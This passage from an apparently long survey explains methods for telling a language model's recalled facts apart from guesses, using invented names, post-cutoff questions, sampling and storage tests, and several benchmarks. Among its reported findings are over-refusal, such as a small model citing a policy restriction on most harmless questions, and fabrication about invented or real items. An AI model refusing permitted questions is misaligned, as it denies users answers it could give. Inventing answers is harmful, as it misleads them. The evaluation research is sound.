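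*LUMOS* concludes from the high probe score and low accuracy on things named once that the model has encoded these facts but fails to express them. The Wikipedia questions about later events cast doubt on this, because they show nearly the same gap, 81% against 48%, although the model can't have encoded the events. The model's answers even agreed slightly more often on these questions than on things named once. Without these questions as a control, the gap and the agreement would both have looked like evidence of stored facts.

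The main analysis in *LUMOS* uses a smaller set of questions about later events, leaving out every question that any of three models answered correctly at least once without options. This guards against facts that leaked into the training text early, but it also removes the lucky guesses that a tester needs to count. The figures above come from the full set.

Models differ widely in how often they attempt questions about events after their cutoff. In *LLMLagBench*, Gemma 3 4B declined 13% of these questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99%. Mistral Small 3.2 declined nearly all questions about 2025, while a model derived from it attempted more and got some right. If a model declines every question, a tester can't measure how well it would have guessed.

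### Invented people, places and terms

Another way to rule out stored facts is to ask about a made-up subject. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2024) does this in reading tests, replacing "Bigos is a stew" with "Zorg is a stew" so that a model has to rely on the passage. If a model were asked about Zorg without the passage, any specific answer would be a guess.

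*PhantomBench* (June 2026) applies this idea on a large scale. Software recombined parts of real names and terms to make 62,411 new ones, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". It discarded any that appeared in Dolma, a public collection of training text with more than 2.6 trillion tokens. Models then answered questions about them in their own words, and another model judged whether each reply declined to answer. The table shows how often four of the 23 models failed to decline when asked about invented events, works and places:

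| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9% | 31% | 14% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 4% | 58% | 38% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |

Most models did much better when asked directly whether the thing existed. The other questions presupposed that it did, and models often accepted this. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" took place, Gemma 3 12B named a town in New York State. Llama had low rates, but it also declined more questions about real things than most models did.

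An invented name can still contain clues. A reader can guess that the Melbourne Screams festival takes place in Melbourne, and that levamisole dermatitis is a skin problem linked to the drug levamisole. *PhantomBench* counts such an answer as a hallucination if it is stated as fact, but as declining if it is presented only as an interpretation of the words. These clues may be one reason every model fabricated places more often than dates for invented events and works. They can't be the only reason, because nearly all the models did the same for invented technical terms, which rarely name a place.

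Some of the items counted as inventions may also be real. In web searches, 4.6% of a checked sample appeared to exist, but removing these items did not change the findings.

Results for invented things may not carry over to obscure real ones. In *PhantomBench*, models' rates of declining questions about the two were strongly correlated across models and question types (0.78), but correlated rates can still differ in size. *HalluHard* (2026) compared the two directly, using the same question templates for made-up and little-known real items. On artworks and research papers, models declined more often when the item was made up and struggled more when it was real. *HalluHard* suggests that obscure real items leave some traces in the training text, while made-up ones usually leave none. If so, a test with invented names underestimates how often a model guesses about obscure real ones.

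### Teaching a model facts about invented people

Researchers can train a model on biographies of invented people, so that they know how often each fact appeared and in what words. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, trained models on such biographies and on questions about half of the people, then asked questions about the other half. When each person had only one biography, the models could memorise the text and still fail nearly all the questions. When the biographies also appeared in other wordings and sentence orders, the models answered most of the questions correctly.

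In the first case, the models had stored the facts in the sense that they could reproduce them by continuing the biography. Counting documents would not reveal the problem, because a hundred identical copies of a page would count as a hundred.

In a related experiment, *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) trained a larger model, OLMo 2 7B, on source material rewritten as textbooks, blog posts or questions and answers. The three formats worked about equally well, and a mixture of all three gave the best results on factual multiple-choice questions. Across eleven sources of rewritten text, accuracy rose with the amount of text (a correlation of 0.68). It did not depend on the size of the rewriting model or on how much that model already knew about the subject.

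*How Do Language Models Learn Facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tracked models during training. The models first learned which answers were common, such as frequent birthplaces. Their performance then stayed level for a while before they learned facts about individual people. On that plateau, a model does about as well as anyone could without knowing the individuals, so its performance there directly measures the guess floor.

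The models began giving confident wrong answers about unfamiliar people at the same time as they learned facts about individuals. Learning to link some names to specific answers evidently also made them give more specific answers about names they had never seen. Fine-tuning the models on new people quickly damaged the facts they had already stored.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples more slowly than those containing facts it could already recall. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions. A fact's presence in the fine-tuning data is therefore weak evidence that the model has stored it, and a wrong answer may concern a fact the model could recall before fine-tuning.

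In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that the answers in unfamiliar finetuning examples influence how a model responds to other unfamiliar questions. If those answers are "I don't know", the model tends to say the same, and if they are specific, it tends to give a specific, plausible answer.

### Test questions in the training text

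Training text sometimes contains the test questions, a problem known as contamination. A model trained on a trivia question next to its answer may reproduce the answer only when the question is worded the same way. Such a model has stored the fact by the definition used here, but its score overstates how well it would answer other questions about the same facts.

*LUMOS* roughly measures the effect in maths. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems with a training part, which OLMo 2's developers included in its training data, and a test part, which they left out. After fine-tuning on example answers, the three sizes of OLMo 2 scored 4–6 percentage points higher on the training part. The same comparison is harder to make for facts, because a model can solve a new maths problem with a method it has learned but usually can't recall a fact that wasn't in its training data. A better check is to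 ask for the fact in new words.

Contamination also affects the controls. Questions about 2025 no longer test guessing once a model has trained on text from that year, and invented names stop working as controls once a published list of them gets into training text. *PhantomBench* includes the software for making new names.

### When the training text disagrees with itself

A search may also find two different answers. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (August 2026) collected 1,094 questions on which published sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. Models were instructed to give every answer they remembered from reputable sources. The best of the 32 models, Kimi K3, gave both answers to 52.4% of the questions and only one to 45.3%. On the other 2.4%, it either gave neither answer or added a wrong one.

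The researchers also counted the documents that supported each answer in a public web collection. Models gave both answers more often when the less common one had more support. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of its document count was associated with a rise of 15 percentage points in how often models gave both. More support for the dominant answer was mostly associated with models giving at least one answer instead of failing. These are correlations, and the collection is only a proxy for each model's training data.

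Giving two answers doesn't prove that a model recalled both. A model that has been told sources may disagree could add a neighbouring date, although it would get no credit if that date were wrong. An explanation is better evidence, and models that gave both dates for Mother Teresa typically included the explanation that she was born on the 26th and baptised on the 27th.

Disagreement between sources also makes ordinary tests harder to grade. One website reported that a New Zealand marriage bill passed its first reading with 78 votes in favour, while a news report gave 80. If the answer key has 80, a grader will mark 78 as wrong and may count it as a fabrication, even if the model accurately recalled it from its training text. Searching that text for the model's answer as well as the one in the key can reveal such cases.

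## How can these measurements be combined in one test?

Training text can show that a model had the chance to learn a fact, and repeated answers can show that it isn't picking at random. Neither is enough to establish recall, but they make different alternative explanations less likely, so a tester learns more by applying several measurements to the same questions than by applying one measurement to more questions. More sampling can't fix a test whose questions are easy to guess, so much of the work is in choosing the questions before the model answers any.

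### Choosing questions and controls

Each question needs one checkable answer that is hard to guess, such as an exact date or the name of a little-known person. For WikiProfile, Calderon and colleagues had a language model with web search try every question. If it found several valid answers or needed clarification, they dropped the fact and all ten of its questions. It also helps to record each question's answer type, so that the tester can estimate a guess floor for each type.

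The test also needs questions about things the model can't have stored. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple way to make them, which is to replace the named person, place or thing that a real question is about with an invented one of the same type and leave every other word unchanged. If the invented name comes from the same naming tradition as the real one, the question can also help to estimate the guess floor.

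That study took its invented names from a set of questions about fictional universes. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that many fictional places probably appear in training text, so a model might recall a detail from a novel instead of guessing. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by building new names from letter pairs found in real names and discarding any that match real places, drugs, diseases or English words.

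*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) asks for the capital of Karvistan, an invented country. A model might decline to answer just because the name sounds made up, so the question set also includes obscure real countries, such as Nauru, and real countries whose names could pass for invented ones, such as Vanuatu.

Questions about real events after the training cutoff are useful because they have right answers. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) wrote questions about things added to Minecraft after March 2025. They removed questions containing a month, a year or words like "recently", because these would have revealed that the subject was new. They kept some questions that a model could get right by assuming that a new item works like an old one. A guess floor should count that kind of success.

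Results are harder to interpret when a test only hides the subject. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) shortened a question about Geronimo's tribe to "Of which tribe was this chief?" and did the same to 141 others. Five open models declined or asked for clarification 34% of the time, but 48% of the answers they gave were right. Either the questions were easy to guess, or the remaining words were enough to identify the subject.

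### Asking the questions

1. Ask each question once, at temperature 0, and allow "I don't know". Count the right answers, wrong answers and refusals.
2. Ask the declined questions again and require an answer.
3. Ask every question in about ten wordings, with and without leave to abstain, and draw several samples of each at temperature 1.
4. Run the storage test, in which the model continues a page that leads up to the fact.
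5. Put the controls through the same steps, using pages about later events for the storage test.
6. Classify each question from the pattern of results.

Only the single answers from the first two steps go into the correction for guessing, because extra wordings would give a guesser extra chances.

Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the first two steps on 16 models, including closed ones, in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*. Their second prompt tells the model to always answer and includes ten example questions with answers. Most models then rarely refuse, and any remaining refusal counts as wrong.

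Ten wordings seem to be enough for sorting errors. Kim and colleagues found that labels based on ten agreed well with labels based on 30 (a kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They recommend plotting how the labels change as the number of wordings grows, to check whether ten is enough for the model under test.

The number of samples depends on what the tester wants to rule out. *FAITH* (2026) uses six. A model with an even chance of answering correctly each time would miss all six only 1.6% of the time, so six misses suggest it lacks the fact. But a model that retrieves a stored fact on 15% of attempts would miss all six 38% of the time.

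In *KScope*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) use statistical tests to decide whether a model mostly fails to give a valid answer, guesses evenly, wavers between a few answers or prefers one. Entropy alone would miss some of these differences. Probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10% have almost the same entropy as 60%, 20% and 20%, but only the second set has a clear favourite. They needed about 100 samples, spread over 20 wordings, before their classifications settled.

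Graders also need a label for replies that deny the question's premise. When asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, Qwen3 32B replied that the armour was not a recognised item and therefore gave 0 points. The armour exists and gives 4 points. Thakur and colleagues don't count this reply as abstention, because the model made a claim it had no basis for. When models had no documents, turning thinking on made 8 of 13 significantly less likely to admit ignorance, and they more often denied the premise instead.

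Graders can agree with each other and still mislabel answers. In Sadi and colleagues' study, two raters agreed on 92.5% of the answers they both marked, but both had labelled many requests for clarification as wrong answers. A later check changed 247 labels.

### From results to the likeliest case

| First reply | Other results | Likeliest case | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right in nearly every wording; storage test passed; invented names don't bring out the same answer | Recall | The model worked the answer out from other facts, or used a cue the controls lack |
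| Right | Right in nearly every wording; similar invented names bring out the same answer | Heuristic guess | The model has stored the fact as well |
| Right | Mostly wrong in other wordings; storage test failed | Lucky guess | The fact is stored but tied to one wording |
| Wrong | Storage test passed | Recall failure | The page's opening made the answer guessable |
| Wrong | Answers vary; storage test failed | Fabrication | The model learned the fact from another page and can't continue this one |
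| Wrong | Same answer every time; storage test failed | Fabrication from a cue or misconception | The answer key is wrong, or the training text contained the error |
| Declined | Right in most wordings when made to answer | Stored fact withheld | A good heuristic guess |
| Declined | Wrong and varied when made to answer; storage test failed | Fact not stored | The storage test missed it |

The table leaves out how confident a reply sounds, because that is a poor guide to whether the reply is right. In Sadi and colleagues' study, 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think", and hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56.

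### A worked example with 1,000 questions

Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly and 300 incorrectly, and declines the other 200. Suppose also that the controls show that 10% of its guesses are right. The 300 wrong answers are then 90% of its guesses, so it guessed about 333 times and was right about 33 times. The other 467 correct answers count as known facts.

When the tester requires answers to the 200 declined questions, the model gets 60 right and 140 wrong. By the same reasoning, the 140 wrong answers imply about 156 guesses, of which about 16 were right by luck. The other 44 or so correct answers were stored facts that the model had declined to give.

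The storage test then brings out the right answer to 120 of the 300 questions the model got wrong. Those 120 are probably recall failures, and the other 180 are probably fabrications. In total, the model seems to have stored about 631 of the facts, although it answered only 500 questions correctly.

| Guess floor | Known facts among right answers | Lucky guesses among right answers | Stored facts behind refusals | Total, with 120 recall failures |
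|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 484 | 16 | 53 | 657 |
| 10% | 467 | 33 | 44 | 631 |
| 20% | 425 | 75 | 25 | 570 |

The estimate for refusals is the least certain. It halves as the floor rises from 5% to 20%, and reaches zero at 30%. The right floor for declined questions may also differ from the floor for the rest, because a model may decline where it has the fewest cues. Even if the floor were exactly 10%, chance would make 60 right answers out of 200 compatible with about 30 to 59 stored facts. If the floor were estimated from 20 right answers to 200 control questions, its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 15%.

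The count of 120 recall failures needs a separate correction. If the model also passes the storage test on 10% of pages about later events, the 180 failures on that test imply 200 facts that it hasn't stored, which leaves 100 recall failures instead of 120. But running the storage test on the 140 declined questions that stayed wrong would probably find more stored facts.

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* provides real data for applying the calculation to refusals. Three models had chosen "Unknown" on true/false logic questions. Without that option, they got about 66% of the same questions right, compared with 50% by chance. Correcting for guessing gives (0.66 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.32, so they could solve about 32% of the questions they had declined. Asking the models why they abstained would not have revealed this, because in at least 94.6% of cases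 their stated reason was that the question was unanswerable.

Requiring answers also shows how well a model chose which questions to decline. In the example, it was wrong on 70% of the declined questions and 37.5% of the others. Pan and colleagues measure this contrast with a Refusal Index, which estimates the rank correlation between a model's chance of declining a question and its chance of getting it wrong. A score of 0 means that refusals are unrelated to errors, and 1 is a perfect score. The model in the example scores about 0.44, while five real models averaged 0.48 on questions from Wikipedia. The index changes much less than accuracy or the refusal rate when a prompt makes a model more cautious. But it needs a large set of questions and counts a lucky guess as an answer the model knew.

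### What the totals imply about one answer

Dividing the 467 known facts by the 500 right answers gives a 93% chance that a right answer picked at random was recalled rather than guessed. The other measurements can then raise or lower that chance for a particular answer.

Suppose the model gives the same answer across ten wordings of a question for 90% of known facts and 20% of lucky guesses. About 420 known facts and 7 lucky guesses would then be stable, so the chance that the model knew the fact behind a stable right answer rises to 98%. About 47 known facts and 27 lucky guesses would be unstable, so the chance falls to 64% for an unstable right answer.

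These percentages apply only if the 20% fits the question. If the subject's name gives away the country, a guess may be as stable as recall, in which case stability doesn't change the chance that the model recalled the answer. That chance also starts below 93%, because the guess floor is higher for such questions. A user who has one answer and no test of similar questions has no starting figure.

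When the model answers wrongly in the example, there is a 40% chance (120/300) that it had stored the fact. Running the storage test on that question is much more informative than this average, unless the page reveals the answer.

### Know2Guess

*Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines answerable and unanswerable questions in one benchmark. Of its 1,200 questions, 960 come from public question sets and fall into three zones: questions about better-known subjects (A), questions about less well-known ones (B), and questions altered to be harder, for instance by suggesting a wrong answer first (C).

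The other 240 questions, in Zone D, have no supported answer. Of these, 96 are about invented things and 84 combine plausible elements into a claim that no source supports. The remaining 60 leave out information needed to answer them. In one, a catalogue credits two editors without identifying the lead editor, and the question is who the lead editor was.

The researchers tested nine open models with 0.25 to 24 billion parameters on 1,080 of the questions. Here are four of them:

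| Model | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 6% | 92% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 44% | 4% | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34% | 36% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 0.1% | 11% |

A test with only unanswerable questions would rank Qwen3-8B first, although that model also declined more than a third of the answerable ones. Refusals also depended on the prompt's wording. A shorter prompt raised Llama's refusal rate in Zone D from 11% to 73%, while its accuracy on the answerable questions fell only from 41% to 37%.

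An even smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, cited a policy restriction on 67% of all questions, including harmless ones. It got 8% of the answerable questions right with the standard prompt. Its published score implies that it got about 29% right when the prompt just asked for its best answer. Some of the additional right answers must have been lucky guesses, but the refusals had clearly hidden a good deal of what the model could recall.

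High scores in Zone D may reflect the wording of the questions. A simple classifier using only words and letter sequences told Zone D questions from the rest with an AUROC of 0.98. Words such as "observatory" and "festival" were typical of Zone D. Meng, Zhang and colleagues therefore don't treat abstention there as proof that a model can detect gaps in its knowledge. Using pairs of questions that differ only in one name would remove most of these clues.

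The benchmark also can't separate recall from lucky guessing. Zone D questions have no right answers, so they show how often a model guesses but not how often its guesses are right. And at least some answerable questions come with options, which make a lucky guess more likely. One lists five vessels that someone might drink from, so a blind guess would be right 20% of the time.

### Pairing each prompt with two hidden worlds

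*Why Didn't It Check?* accounts for lucky guesses by giving each prompt two hidden versions. The prompt shows a table of five candidates with one value missing. In one version, the missing value makes a particular candidate the right answer, and in the other, no candidate can be established as the right answer. A model that names that candidate without looking up the value therefore scores exactly half across the pair, however plausible its guess seemed.

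A program can also detect unsupported answers without knowing which version is in use. It tries every possible value for the missing entry. If the right answer changes with the value, any definite answer the model gives without a look-up is a guess. Qwen3-32B guessed in 33 of 512 responses, and Gemma 4 31B in none. Nearly all the prompts that led to a guess did so with only one of two random seeds, so a single sample per prompt would have missed many of them.

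The study then resumed the conversation after each of Qwen's 33 guesses, in three ways. Qwen withdrew all 33 guesses when it received a value that ruled them out. It kept all 33 when the value supported them, and also when it received an equally long reply with no information. The evidence must therefore have caused the withdrawals, since another turn alone had no effect. However, the puzzles were artificial, and the study tested one set-up of each model.

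This design can't be applied directly to closed-book questions, because a tester can't hide a fact the model has already stored. A researcher could instead train two copies of a small model on text that is identical except for an invented chemist's birthplace, which is Graz in one version and Linz in the other. Any cue in her surname would push both copies towards the same town, so if each copy consistently names the town from its own training text, its answer must come from what it learned about her. Repeating this with many invented people would rule out luck.

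### What closed models allow

All six steps use only the model's replies, so they can be carried out on a closed model. Calderon and colleagues estimate that fully profiling a leading model on WikiProfile costs about $500. Using fewer samples or leaving out the multiple-choice questions would reduce the cost. Token probabilities can be unavailable even for open models. The service that Sadi and colleagues used did not return them.

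A tester who has the model's weights can add probes and causal tracing. These are most useful when the model answers correctly however the question is worded, because the tester can't tell recall from a stable heuristic guess by the replies alone. Access to the training text lets a tester check whether it contains the fact and whether a repeated error came from a source in it. Training two copies on different facts requires control of the training.

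Users of closed models also depend on the developer's stated training cutoff. Thakur and colleagues check for leaks by asking their questions about later events without providing any documents, since a model that often answers correctly may have been trained on the new pages. But a high score could also come from good guessing, which would make it part of the guess floor. Repeating the check with only the questions that are hardest to guess, such as those with exact numbers as answers, would help distinguish a leak from a high guess floor.
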